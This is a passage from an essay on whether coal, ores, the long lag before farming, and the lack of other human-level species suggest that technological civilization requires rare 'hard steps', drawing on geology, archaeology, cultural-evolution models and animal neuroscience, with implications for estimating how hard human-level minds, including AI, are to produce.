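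An influential theory held that most of the Earth's coal also required an accident of evolution. Trees contain lignin, the tough material that stiffens wood. If fungi could not yet digest lignin when the first great forests grew, dead wood would have piled up until they evolved the ability. Morton (2016), in *Lack of fungi did not lead to copious Carboniferous coal*, describes the proposed gap as about 60 million years, starting when forests spread about 360 million years ago. In 2012, a comparison of dozens of fungal genomes seemed to confirm the idea. DOE JGI, the American genome laboratory that sequenced most of them, announced that the arrival of lignin-eating fungi had ended the age of coal formation.

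If this theory is right, large coal deposits depended on trees evolving tens of millions of years before anything could eat them, and many forested planets might have very little coal.

Matthew Nelsen and his colleagues tested the theory in 2016 against the chemistry of coal, the fossil record and the family tree of fungi, and rejected it. Many Carboniferous seams consist mainly of the bark of lycopsids, tree-sized relatives of today's clubmosses, and this bark contained little lignin. Coal did not build up faster when plants with more lignin replaced the lycopsids, although it should have if indigestible lignin were the cause. Fossils from the period also show plenty of decay. Fungi that digest lignin may already have existed before the Carboniferous, and some other fungi and bacteria can break it down too.

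Nelsen and colleagues attribute the coal to geology and climate instead. The continents were colliding to form the supercontinent Pangaea. As mountains rose, the land beside them sank, forming basins in the wet tropics. Kevin Boyce, one of the researchers, said in Stanford News (2016) that geological processes independent of biology largely govern coal accumulation. National Geographic's *Getting to the Root of How Earth's Massive Coal Seams Formed* adds that the forests were so productive that plants died faster than they could decay.

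The Carboniferous peak may have needed an unusual combination of climate and moving continents, but coal in general did not. *Why was most of the Earth's coal made all at once?* describes another major period of coal formation in North America, around the time the dinosaurs died out. The Rocky Mountains were then rising next to a sinking basin in a warm, wet climate. Australia and India have large deposits from the Permian period, and Japan industrialized with the help of coal less than 66 million years old. Germany has much younger lignite, a soft brown coal, and Fernihough and O'Rourke note that lignite helped bring the steam engine to Prussia. Peat, which can become coal, is still forming today.

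Oil, unlike coal, comes mostly from plankton and algae that sank into oxygen-poor mud on the floor of a sea or lake. Burial heats the mud, typically to between 60 and 150 °C, and the remains turn into oil, which collects where a layer of dense rock stops it from rising. None of this requires land plants, and some of the Earth's oil is more than a billion years old, so a planet could have oil without coal.

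Oil was not necessary for the first industrialization. Coal provided 92 percent of the energy in England and Wales in the 1850s, before the oil industry had really begun. It is harder to say whether oil or gas could have replaced coal. A society without engines would find both difficult to reach, but not impossible. Salt makers in Sichuan drilled wells hundreds of metres deep with bamboo and iron tools, and burned natural gas to boil the brine.

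### How ores form

Metals are found throughout the Earth's crust but are usually too thinly spread to smelt. Iron makes up about 5 percent of the crust and 50 percent or more of a good iron ore, so it has to be concentrated only about tenfold. Copper makes up about 0.006 percent of the crust, so even an ore with 1 percent copper, which is poor by the standards of ancient miners, is more than 150 times as rich as average rock.

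Water helped form many metal ores. Hot water moving through rock near a body of magma dissolves metals and leaves them behind where it cools. Many of the largest copper deposits, including those of the Andes, formed above places where one tectonic plate sinks beneath another. Near the surface, air and rainwater can turn copper ores into green and blue minerals that are easy to recognise and smelt. Rivers concentrate tin and gold by washing away lighter grains.

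The largest iron deposits formed when microbes released oxygen into the early oceans, which held a great deal of dissolved iron. The iron turned to rust and settled on the sea floor. Most of these deposits are more than 1.8 billion years old. People can start making iron without such a deposit. Groundwater still carries iron into bogs, where it meets oxygen and forms lumps of ore, and Scandinavian smiths used this bog ore for many centuries. A planet whose air can support fire has plenty of oxygen, so it is likely to have iron ore too.

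Stern and Gerya's condition of long-lasting plate tectonics is more relevant to copper and tin. A planet without moving plates would lack most deposits of the Andean kind, but volcanoes and hot springs could still produce some. A lack of tin would rule out ordinary bronze but not iron. The peoples of the Andes and of Eurasia learned to smelt metal independently, with different ores, so metalworking on Earth did not depend on a single lucky deposit.

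### Why there was only one Industrial Revolution

Farming began in at least seven places, but the shift to coal, steam and machines began only in Britain. This single origin is weak evidence that industrialization was very improbable, because the new technology spread too quickly for anyone else to invent it independently. By about 1850, coke smelting and steam engines were in use in all the coalfields of Belgium, northern France and western Germany. In some cases from biology, too, the first success prevented later independent ones.

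The fact that industrialization began only once is weak evidence about how likely it was. Suppose five regions are each ready to industrialize, and each would take 1,000 years on average without outside help. The first would then succeed after about 200 years on average. If the technology takes a century to spread, the chance that none of the other four industrializes independently in that time is e^(−4 × 100/1,000), or about 67 percent. Industrialization would be practically certain within a few thousand years, yet in most such worlds it would begin only once.

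Other places had partial successes. People burned coal in medieval China, and Chinese ironworkers were smelting iron with it by the eleventh century. In the seventeenth century the Netherlands had enough peat to make bricks, brew beer and refine sugar on a large scale. Britain also had foreign help, bringing in miners from Germany and engineers from France. Warde concludes that Britain simply had a commercial economy close to shallow coal at a time when modest improvements in transport could bring it to most of the population. He thinks this combination was nearly unique at the time but needed no special cause.

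### How rare are fuel and ores?

Fuel and ores are part of a planet's endowment. Both still form, but so slowly that a farming species has to use what is already there. For such a species, they are close to a try-once condition. Over the planet's history, coal is better described as having an environmental window. There was hardly any before forests spread, but it has been plentiful for the past 300 million years, so it cannot explain why technology appeared so recently.

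If technology requires coal, the observation selection effect makes the presence of coal on Earth poor evidence about other planets. The amount of coal is slightly more informative. Britain mined roughly 2.3 billion tons between 1750 and 1850, based on Wrigley's output figures. The world's proven reserves today are about a trillion tonnes, more than 400 times as much. If planets with enough coal were extremely rare, and planets with even more were rarer still, we should expect to live on one that had barely enough. Earth has far more than that, which suggests that planets with enough coal are not extremely rare. This argument is limited because early miners could reach only shallow coal, and it would fail if planets tend to have either a great deal of coal or none.

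Coal is better evidence because it formed repeatedly, on several continents, from different kinds of plants, in periods tens or hundreds of millions of years apart. Every case depended on the Earth's land, water and moving plates, so they show only that coal is likely on a planet that already has forests, wet lowlands and sinking basins. The evidence gives no reason to think that fewer than about one in ten such planets have usable fuel, and most may have it. Iron ore is probably more common, while copper and tin are harder to judge.

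We have no good estimate of how many planets have forests and moving plates. If few do, it is because the land, oxygen and plate tectonics that fuel and ores depend on are rare. Treating fuel and ores as independent preconditions would count much of that rarity twice.

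## The long lag between modern humans and civilization

When *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, coal and ores were already in the ground, and other hominins had been using fire for hundreds of thousands of years. Yet nobody seems to have farmed until about 11,500 years ago, and the first cities and writing are only 5,000 to 6,000 years old. If technology required only human-level intelligence, this lag would be hard to explain.

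In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2013) calls the lag between modern humans and civilization the sapient paradox. He asks why, if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago, people started building villages, towns and cities only in the last 10,000 years.

In *Becoming Human*, Renfrew (2006) infers that minds were modern so early mainly from the history of human migration. People left Africa 60,000 to 50,000 years ago and spread to Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas. Their descendants all have language and are born with much the same abilities, which would be a strange coincidence if those abilities had evolved after the groups separated. Renfrew concludes that a child born 60,000 years ago had nearly the same innate capacities as a child born today, and that culture produced almost all the changes since.

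The history of cities supports him. People built cities independently in Mesopotamia and in Mexico, and the two populations had probably been separated for more than 30,000 years. The mental abilities that cities require are therefore older than that separation, unless they evolved twice.

| Years ago | Place | Find |
|---|---|---|
| At least 476,000 | Kalambo Falls, Zambia | Two logs cut to fit together, from before *Homo sapiens* |
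| About 300,000 | Olorgesailie, Kenya | Pigments, and obsidian from distant sources |
| About 300,000 | Jebel Irhoud, Morocco | Oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils |
| About 160,000 | Herto, Ethiopia | Skulls of an adult and a child |
| At least 142,000 | Bizmoune, Morocco | Shell beads |
| About 90,000 | Katanda, DR Congo | Barbed bone harpoon points |
| About 75,000 | Blombos, South Africa | Engraved ochre and shell beads |
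| About 60,000 | Umhlatuzana, South Africa | Stone arrow tips with traces of plant poison |
| At least 51,000 | Sulawesi, Indonesia | Painting of a pig with human-like figures |
| About 45,000 | Europe | Art, ornaments, bone tools and fine blades together |
| About 11,500 | Fertile Crescent | Farming |
| 6,000–5,000 | Mesopotamia | Cities, then writing |

### Did the brain change late?

According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the orthodox view in archaeology was for a long time that a complete package of modern behavior appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributed this to a genetic change in the brain at about that date. As quoted by the archaeology news site Stone Pages (2009), he argued that the new behaviors "significantly enhanced human fitness" and so reflected biological evolution, not just history. If Klein is right, much of the lag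 before civilization occurred because the human brain still had to evolve further.

*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) raises two difficulties for this theory. A mutation that arose so late would have had to spread around the world after people had dispersed, or some populations today would lack it. It also could not explain the beads, engravings and harpoons that people in Africa made tens of thousands of years earlier.

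Geneticists have not found a mutation that fits. One candidate was a variant of FOXP2, a gene that people need for normal speech, but American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports that Neanderthals had the variant too. A newer candidate is TKTL1, a gene whose protein differs by one amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. Pinson and colleagues found in 2022 that the modern version leads to more nerve cells in the developing brains of laboratory animals. But people on every continent carry this version, so it probably arose before their ancestors separated. Other researchers have since found the older version in some living people, so the modern one is unlikely to be essential to a modern mind.

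Fossil skulls are some evidence for a more gradual change. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used CT scans to reconstruct the inside of fossil braincases. Brains had reached their present size by 300,000 years ago, but the braincases were long and low, and the round shape typical of people today appeared only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This could matter for thinking, because a baby's head becomes round in the months around birth, when the brain is growing fast and forming many of its connections. The change also ended at about the time art and complex tools became common.

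However, a braincase can also change shape because of the face attached to it. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, found a way to separate the effects of the face from those of the brain. A child's brain has almost stopped growing by the age of five or six, while the face goes on growing until adulthood. A difference caused by brain structure should therefore already be visible in children of about that age, whereas one caused by the face should appear mainly in adults.

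They compared modern skulls with fossils from Herto and from two sites in Israel, Skhul and Qafzeh, that are 120,000 to 100,000 years old. The insides of the braincases differed clearly between fossil and modern adults (P = 0.002), but not significantly between fossil and modern children (P = 0.36). After the researchers adjusted for the larger faces of early humans, the fossil children fell well within the modern range. They concluded that the brain has not changed substantially in the past 200,000 years.

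This is the best direct evidence against a late change in the brain, but it comes from only three fossil children, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference. Braincases also can't show how the nerve cells inside them were connected. Fisher and Gunz (2018) acknowledge in *Frequently asked questions* that without fossil brain tissue, nobody knows what brain changes, if any, went with the rounder shape.

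### Early ability, unevenly expressed

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that the supposedly European innovations had appeared in Africa one at a time over more than 200,000 years. In their view, the change only seemed sudden in Europe because people arrived there with many of these innovations already developed.

In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) review two more decades of African finds. They agree that there was no revolution, but they also reject the idea of steady progress across the continent. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted for different lengths of time and often vanished. Long periods passed with little change. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout but expressed them differently depending on circumstances, such as population size and how well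 connected groups were.

A lack of ornaments or art at an early site is also weak evidence that its people could not have made them. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes examined the belongings of three African forager groups living today and found that these belongings would leave very little lasting evidence of symbolic behavior. Foragers who are often on the move own few things, mostly made of wood, hide or fiber. An archaeologist who judged these groups by what survives in the ground might wrongly conclude that they lacked modern minds.

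Language leaves no physical trace before writing, so researchers have tried to date it from family trees of human populations. Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) combined 15 genetic studies and estimated that the first major split among living populations occurred about 135,000 years ago, when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from those of everyone else. Both branches have full language, so the capacity for it should be at least that old. Renfrew used the same reasoning with a later separation.

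The date is uncertain, though. Schlebusch and colleagues, using ancient DNA from southern Africa, put the same split between 350,000 and 260,000 years ago, which would make language as old as the species. But the populations kept interbreeding, so a useful gene could have spread from one to the other after the split, which would allow a later date for language.

Discover's *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation* also attacks Renfrew's premise that human genes have hardly changed in 50,000 years. The critics are right that evolution did not stop. The ability of many adults to digest milk is only a few thousand years old, and in a 2024 preprint Akbari and colleagues reported signs of natural selection at hundreds of places in the genome among people in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years. Some of the variants that became more common are associated today with more years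 of schooling, but the researchers say it is unclear what those variants did in the past. These changes don't explain why farming and cities began, because people started both in regions whose populations had no part in them.

Human minds were very likely like ours by 60,000 years ago, and fairly likely by 135,000 to 160,000 years ago. The evidence for 300,000 years ago is much thinner. Modern minds therefore preceded farming by at least about 50,000 years, and probably by well over 100,000. This also helps explain why nobody farmed in the warm period about 125,000 years ago, when the climate may have been good enough. People then probably had the necessary brains, which makes it more likely that they lacked the knowledge or were too few.

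### How a small population can lose a skill

Nobody knew how to farm 125,000 years ago, and people may have had few others to learn anything from. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a simple model to show how the size of a population could limit what its members know.

Suppose that a number, z, measures how good someone is at a skill such as making fishing nets. Each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person alive. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α, which is larger for more difficult skills. Learners also vary by an amount β, and a few of them, through luck or talent, end up better than the expert. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

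Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who learns the skill exceptionally well for the next generation to copy. The skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 83 learners for a skill with an α/β of 5 and about 616 for a harder one with an α/β of 7. A population of 300 would get steadily better at the easier skill and worse at the harder one, even though the same brains were learning both.

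Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have a simpler set of tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues extended the model to groups scattered over a landscape. In their simulations, learners first copied a parent and could then copy another adult, and more skilled adults attracted more learners. People also moved between groups. Each simulation ran for 100 generations.

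Adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference. How densely the groups were packed and how far people moved mattered more, since a visitor can bring in a better technique from elsewhere. When Powell and colleagues made one half of the simulated world ten times as dense as the other, people in the dense half stayed more skilled, even though the two halves were in contact.

They then looked for a real-world critical density. From the DNA of living people, they estimated that Europe had an effective population of about 2,900 when the full package appeared there 45,000 years ago, or about one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Effective population is a genetic measure and is usually much smaller than a headcount. Sub-Saharan Africa reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, not long before harpoons and engraved ochre appeared there. If the model is right, no change in the brain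 is needed to explain either date.

The match is weaker than it looks, because the European estimate could be anywhere from 280 to 16,000, and the critical density is uncertain by the same factor. Powell and colleagues also report several misfits. Their method predicts modern behavior in southern Asia about 52,000 years ago, but the first evidence is from about 30,000 years ago. It also does not explain why many of the African innovations disappeared between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and returned for good only around 40,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues suggest that a worsening climate reduced the population in ways their genetic method could not detect.

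Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the whole approach. They argue that the result depends on learners seeking out the most skilled people, but children in most small societies that anthropologists have studied learn mainly from their parents. When learners copy only a parent, or whatever behavior is most common, a larger population gives no advantage. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* adds that the effect also depends on how one defines complexity. If a complex skill is one whose parts depend heavily on one another, population size matters only under some conditions.

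Vaesen and colleagues think the evidence is just as unfavorable. Bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes Tasmanians still had when Europeans arrived. Newer genetic estimates suggest that Africa's population was shrinking when modern behavior appeared there. The researchers also found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for how complex a society's tools were. Two supported population size. Four of the other six found that only environmental risk mattered, perhaps because people need more specialized tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation.

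These criticisms make it doubtful that population size was the main cause of the changes in Africa and Europe. They don't rule out that skills can disappear while brains stay the same. People in southern Africa made beads and fine blades, and their descendants went without them for thousands of years. The eight studies also compared fairly small societies with one another, so they don't test whether a few thousand scattered foragers could have supported smiths, scribes and engineers.

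### Slow accumulation

Even if no skill is ever lost, a society has to build technology on what earlier generations discovered. Nobody could invent a steam engine without metalworking, or discover metalworking without fire. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that grows through social learning beyond what one person could work out in a lifetime.

To find out when cumulative culture began, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. Using other primates' tools and toolmaking experiments, they estimated that people could manage about six steps without inherited knowledge. Hominins stayed within that limit until 1.8 million years ago and hardly exceeded it for more than a million years after that. Their tools became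 clearly more complex only after about 600,000 years ago, with up to 18 steps. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that this may have been before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

So people may have been accumulating knowledge for twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Scerri and Will argue for a much later date, because they think populations in Africa took many thousands of years to reach the critical mass at which knowledge accumulates reliably. The two views are compatible if early accumulation was weak and easily interrupted. A toolmaking sequence of 18 steps shows that people learned from their predecessors, but not that each generation knew more than the last.

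Slow accumulation could explain the lag without a special event to end it. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* discusses why humans were an ordinary and even rare species for most of their 300,000 years, and proposes that cultural knowledge can, under some circumstances, grow faster than exponentially. New knowledge lets more people survive, and more people with more ideas to combine make the next discovery sooner. Suppose the stock of knowledge took 150,000 years to double and each later doubling took half as long as the one before. It would have doubled five times after about 290,600 years. The sixth doubling would take less than 5,000 years and the seventh less than 2,500. Growth would look like a very long quiet period followed by an explosion, even though the rule of growth never changed.

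The record is not as smooth as this. A pure growth curve also doesn't explain why people with no contact, in places as different as China and Mexico, began farming within a few thousand years of one another. The end of the ice age explains that better, but climate alone doesn't explain why nobody farmed 125,000 years ago.

Together, the two explanations can account for the whole lag. In the last warm period before the Holocene, the climate was suitable, but there was probably too little knowledge or too few people. By 50,000 years ago, people in many regions had bows, needles or nets, but the ice age had made farming very difficult. The Holocene was the first long warm period that began when people were ready to farm. Nobody has tested this combined account directly. It allows for some improvement in the brain before 60,000 years ago but doesn't require any.

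### What the lag is evidence for

The lag shows that human-level minds do not immediately produce a technological civilization. Even by the most cautious dating, people with brains like ours lived without farms for about 50,000 years, or some 2,000 generations.

By itself, though, the lag does not show that a hard step lay between modern humans and civilization. Three hundred thousand years is long compared with recorded history, but it is only about 0.005 percent of a habitable period of 5.5 billion years. A hard step would very rarely be completed in so short a time, so the lag most resembles a step that is quick on a planetary timescale.

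A delay can still make civilizations somewhat rarer, because a species may die out before developing one. Mammal species last roughly a million years on average. If *Homo sapiens* had faced an ordinary risk of extinction, its chance of surviving a lag of 300,000 years would have been e^(−0.3), or about 74 percent. The risk may have been higher because the population was so small. But even at five times the ordinary risk, more than a fifth of such species would have survived, which is far too many for extinction during the lag to make civilizations as rare as they would be under the hard-step argument.

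### Where accumulated culture belongs

Accumulated culture is hard to classify because it is neither a bodily trait, like a hand, nor a property of one brain. Renfrew's example is weight. Traders in the Indus Valley civilization used stone cubes as standard weights about 4,000 years ago. He suggests that the idea began when people held an object in each hand and felt that the two balanced. Once people agreed on standard weights, they could compare quantities of different goods and fix rates of exchange. A child today learns in an afternoon what took many generations to develop, and the brain has not changed between the people who had no such idea and that child.

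Culture involves both the ability to learn from others and the knowledge learned. The ability is a cognitive step, because someone who could not follow a demonstration, understand what a teacher meant or remember a long sequence of actions would be less intelligent. AI engineers therefore need to build it or find a substitute. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Denton and colleagues on why only humans have cumulative culture to a high degree, given how useful it is. They suggest that several barriers keep other species from developing it. If one barrier is the difficulty of copying accurately, cumulative culture could be rare partly for cognitive reasons. But if the barriers are mostly small groups and short lives, its rarity is little evidence of how hard minds are to design.

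Knowing how to smelt copper is a technology-only step, because people who have never seen metal can reason perfectly well. Language, counting and writing are harder to classify, because they change how well a person thinks. A child who grew up without language would probably never reason like other adults, despite having a normal brain at birth. These inventions are best classed as supporting steps, because a developing mind needs them but gets them from other people rather than from its genes.

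Engineers already have most of this knowledge in writing and can give it to a machine, so they don't have to wait for a society of machines to rediscover arithmetic. If much of what a modern adult can do comes from culture, natural selection only had to produce a brain that could learn from other people and occasionally add something, not one that could invent mathematics unaided.

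## Are there human-level minds without technology?

For at least 50,000 years, people had minds like ours but no farms, cities or metal. Other species could have reached the same level and never gone further. If human-level intelligence evolves easily but bodies that can build things are rare, then the Earth should have produced several intelligent species that never built anything.

This prediction applies only to requirements that differ between species on one planet, such as good hands or life on land. It does not apply to coal or breathable air, which any land animal could have used. If planets with coal are rare, it does not follow that a planet with coal should be full of intelligent animals that cannot build.

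### A suggestion and a reply

In 2021, a reader of an online forum post about routes to human-level AI suggested that human-level minds had already existed without technology. The reader pointed out that humans have several unusual traits besides intelligence: we live long, have long childhoods, depend on one another, have very dexterous hands and live on land, where things burn. Earlier species might have been as intelligent as we are but lacked one of these traits, and died out without leaving anything we would recognise.

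Estimates of the computing power needed to evolve intelligence artificially, like Shulman and Bostrom's, treat the whole history of nervous systems as what it took to produce one success. If that history produced ten human-level species, each took about a tenth of the estimated computation. Engineers would not have to wait for hands to evolve, because they could give a clumsy simulated species some other way to act on its surroundings.

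Daniel_Eth, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that any species outside the genus *Homo* had been as intelligent as humans. One reason was that dexterity and intelligence each make the other more useful. Long life, a varied diet, social living and language may reinforce intelligence in the same way, so evolution would tend to produce these traits together.

Another reason was that the most intelligent birds and mammals seem to have become gradually more intelligent over the past 100 million years or more, which makes it hard to say when an earlier species could have reached the human level. Daniel_Eth added that it would take ten or more such species, not closely related, to lower the computing estimate even tenfold. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate already spans 13 powers of ten, so a tenfold reduction would hardly matter. But Daniel_Eth agreed that some of evolution's bottlenecks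 would not be obstacles for engineers. For example, the Earth's climate may have escaped runaway heat or cold partly by luck, but a simulation can keep the climate stable.

Even one such species would matter more than its effect on the computing estimate suggests. The observation selection effect that applies to our own existence would not apply to a second human-level species from a different line of animals, so that species would be strong evidence that no extraordinary luck was needed after its line separated from ours. Their common ancestor could still have passed a hard step, as Daniel_Eth noted.

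### What the cleverest animals can do

Dolphins are the most obvious candidates, because they have large brains and no hands. Some bottlenose dolphins in Australia protect their beaks with sponges while they search the sea floor, and calves learn this from their mothers. Lingam and colleagues cite evidence that sea animals, chiefly whales, dolphins and the octopus family, can recognise themselves in mirrors, tell numbers apart and communicate in complex ways. But nobody has shown that dolphin whistles amount to a language, or that dolphins improve on one another's inventions from one generation to the next. It is hard to be sure, because researchers see little of what dolphins do at sea, and a culture of sounds alone would leave no objects to collect.

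The other candidates are easier to observe:

- **Elephants** use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that judged them comparable to the non-human great apes.
- **Crows** make tools from sticks and leaves in the wild, pass on ways of using them, and deceive one another to protect their stores of food. Parrots have comparable mental abilities.
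- **Octopuses** have good memories and use tools. Some carry coconut shells around to hide in later. But most live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little time to learn and nobody to teach them.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that most of these animals, with the possible exception of whales and dolphins, have organs that can use tools. Beaks and trunks are worse than hands for making things, but they are good enough to reveal a human-level mind. A person who had to do everything with a pair of tongs would still invent far more than a crow does with its beak. So elephants and crows lack something besides hands.

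Shulman's talk offers three ways to interpret these animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from their current level. There may be a hard step between their level and ours. Or the worm-like ancestor we share with them may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. We can add a fourth interpretation. Designs for human-level minds may be easy enough to find, but the benefits of further intelligence may seldom outweigh its drawbacks for an animal.

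In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. He compares the opposite view to *Planet of the Apes*, in which other apes are ready to take over as the intelligent species. Daniel_Eth similarly points out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once. This weakens Moravec's comparison between intelligence and flight.

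South American monkeys are a useful test because they have hands. Their ancestors reached the continent more than 30 million years ago, and some capuchins now crack nuts with stones, but none of these monkeys has come close to human intelligence. Hands and plenty of time were evidently not enough to produce it, at least in animals living mostly in trees.

### Why brain size and neuron counts mislead

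The case for whales rests partly on the size of their brains. Sperm whale brains can weigh more than 9 kg, about six times as much as ours. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so biologists often divide an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body. *Homo* has the highest ratio, and *Genetic basis of brain size evolution in cetaceans* gives values of 4 to 5 for some dolphins, which is higher than for non-human primates. Baleen whales, which have very large bodies, average only 0.21. According to *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, the ratio rose sharply in toothed whales about 34 million years ago, mainly because their bodies shrank.

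Neuron counts seemed to offer a better comparison. Earlier studies had estimated that the cerebral cortex has about 13 billion neurons in a minke whale and more than 37 billion in a pilot whale, compared with 16 billion in a human. The reader on the forum cited counts like these, and Daniel_Eth replied that whales have a thin cortex with widely spaced neurons and slow connections between them.

Newer evidence suggests that the counts themselves were wrong. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, divided the cortex of half a minke whale's brain into 148 blocks. They turned each block into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons, and counted samples. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, a quarter of the earlier figure. They suspect the earlier study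 sampled too little, because it counted at most 215 neurons per brain, from 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000.

| Animal | Brain weight (kg) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.46 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 4.42 | 5.6 |
| Fin whale | 7.10 | 5.2 (predicted) |
| Minke whale | 2.68 | 3.2 |
| Pilot whale | 2.82 | 3.0 (predicted) |
| Baboon | 0.15 | 2.9 |
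| Rhesus monkey | 0.09 | 1.7 |

The new count comes from a single whale, but the researchers expect individuals to differ by 20 to 50 percent, which is much less than a fourfold error. The figures for dolphins and other toothed whales are weaker evidence because they are predicted from brain weight. For a bottlenose dolphin with a 1.6 kg brain, the researchers' formula gives about 2.1 billion neurons, not many more than a rhesus monkey has.

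If cortical neuron counts reliably measured intelligence, this would nearly settle the matter. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues consider them the best anatomical guide, and they place whales between monkeys and great apes. They also say there is no solid behavioral evidence that whales and dolphins equal great apes. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that the link between neuron counts and intelligence is ambiguous even among primates. Experiments within species have also had mixed results. Guppies bred for larger brains seem to have performed better, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect.

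The location of the neurons also matters. An elephant has about 260 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but about 46 are in its cerebellum, which helps control movement, for every one in its cortex. Many of them may serve the trunk. Brain size can also lead us to underestimate birds. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds hold on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight.

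Neurons also differ between species. The minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer points of contact than a giraffe's, and they contain a protein that may make them use much of their energy to produce heat. One of the researchers, Paul Manger, has long argued that whales evolved large brains to cope with cold water, not to think. His critics reply that toothed whales became smaller as the oceans cooled, whereas cold usually favours larger bodies, which lose heat more slowly. The new counts remove one of the main reasons to think whales might be as intelligent as humans, but they don't measure intelligence.

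### Would an extinct species have left traces?

The reader's suggestion was mainly about extinct species. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilization from millions of years before ours. They concluded that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossils of the builders if the civilization were more than about 4 million years old. Dinosaurs have left only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons, so a species that existed as briefly as ours has could be missing entirely from the fossil record. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface, and the oldest large area of land surface still exposed is only about 1.8 million years old.

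An industrial society would leave chemical traces over a much wider area. Ours will probably appear as a layer a few centimetres thick, with an unusual mix of carbon isotopes, extra metals and perhaps plastic. Several of these signals resemble those left by natural events, such as sudden warming. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that geologists could also look for places that had been mined on a large scale. The shallow coal and rich ores that early miners found are some evidence that nobody had mined there before, although erosion exposes new deposits over millions of years.

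However, these methods would not detect the species we are looking for, because a species that never built anything would leave only its bones. Schmidt and Frank excluded societies without industry, and probably any that lived in the ocean.

Schmidt and Frank mention a more useful, indirect test, which is to look for animals whose brain size or social behavior suggests that they could have given rise to a more intelligent species. Many smaller-brained hominins left fossils, for example. An earlier human-level species would probably also have had large-brained ancestors and relatives, and the whole group is less likely than a single species to have left no fossils. Palaeontologists can estimate brain size from the inside of a fossil skull, and they have found no such group. This supports Daniel_Eth's argument from gradual trends, though the test could miss an animal with a small, densely packed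 brain like a crow's.

### How many such species should we expect?

Suppose that human-level minds arise at random among animals, and that a fraction p of the species with such minds also have bodies suited to technology. The chance that the first human-level species is also the first technological one is then p. The rarer suitable bodies are, the more intelligent species without technology should come before the first one with it. On average, there should be nine if p is one in ten and 999 if p is one in a thousand.

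We might have missed them, of course. If each had a chance d of leaving evidence that we would recognise, the chance of finding no sign of any of them is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If p and d are both one in ten, the chance of finding nothing is about 53 percent, so finding nothing would be unsurprising. If d is one in two instead, the chance falls to 18 percent. But if p is one in a thousand, meaning that only one intelligent species in a thousand has the right body, the chance is about 1 percent, even when d is one in ten.

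The value of d is a guess, and it could be low. A species that lasted a million years at some random time in the past 100 million would have only a 1 percent chance of being alive today, so the evidence would have to come mostly from fossils. Still, the calculation suggests that the absence of other human-level species is weak evidence against a mild bodily bottleneck and fairly strong evidence against an extreme one. (It also sets aside the question of whether such minds would themselves count as observers.)

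The calculation assumes that minds evolve regardless of the bodies they are in, which Daniel_Eth denied. If intelligence beyond a crow's level benefits only animals with good hands, nearly every human-level species will have them. We should then expect no human-level minds without hands, however easy such minds are to design, and hands would be a supporting step.

Dolphins and crows make this explanation harder to accept in full. They evolved considerable intelligence without hands, perhaps because it helped them deal with one another or find food. Anyone defending the explanation has to say why the benefits of intelligence would stop growing well short of the human level. They might, because larger brains also have drawbacks, but nobody has measured where the benefits stop.

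The absence of other human-level minds also fits the view that workable designs for them are very hard to find, and nothing about the animals clearly favours either explanation. But this absence makes it unlikely that human-level minds were common on Earth and nearly all lacked the means to build technology.

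## Working out how much a rare non-cognitive step should change the estimate

Nobody knows how likely it is that a particular step was hard, so the probabilities below are only illustrative. They show how the inference works and roughly how large its effect could be.

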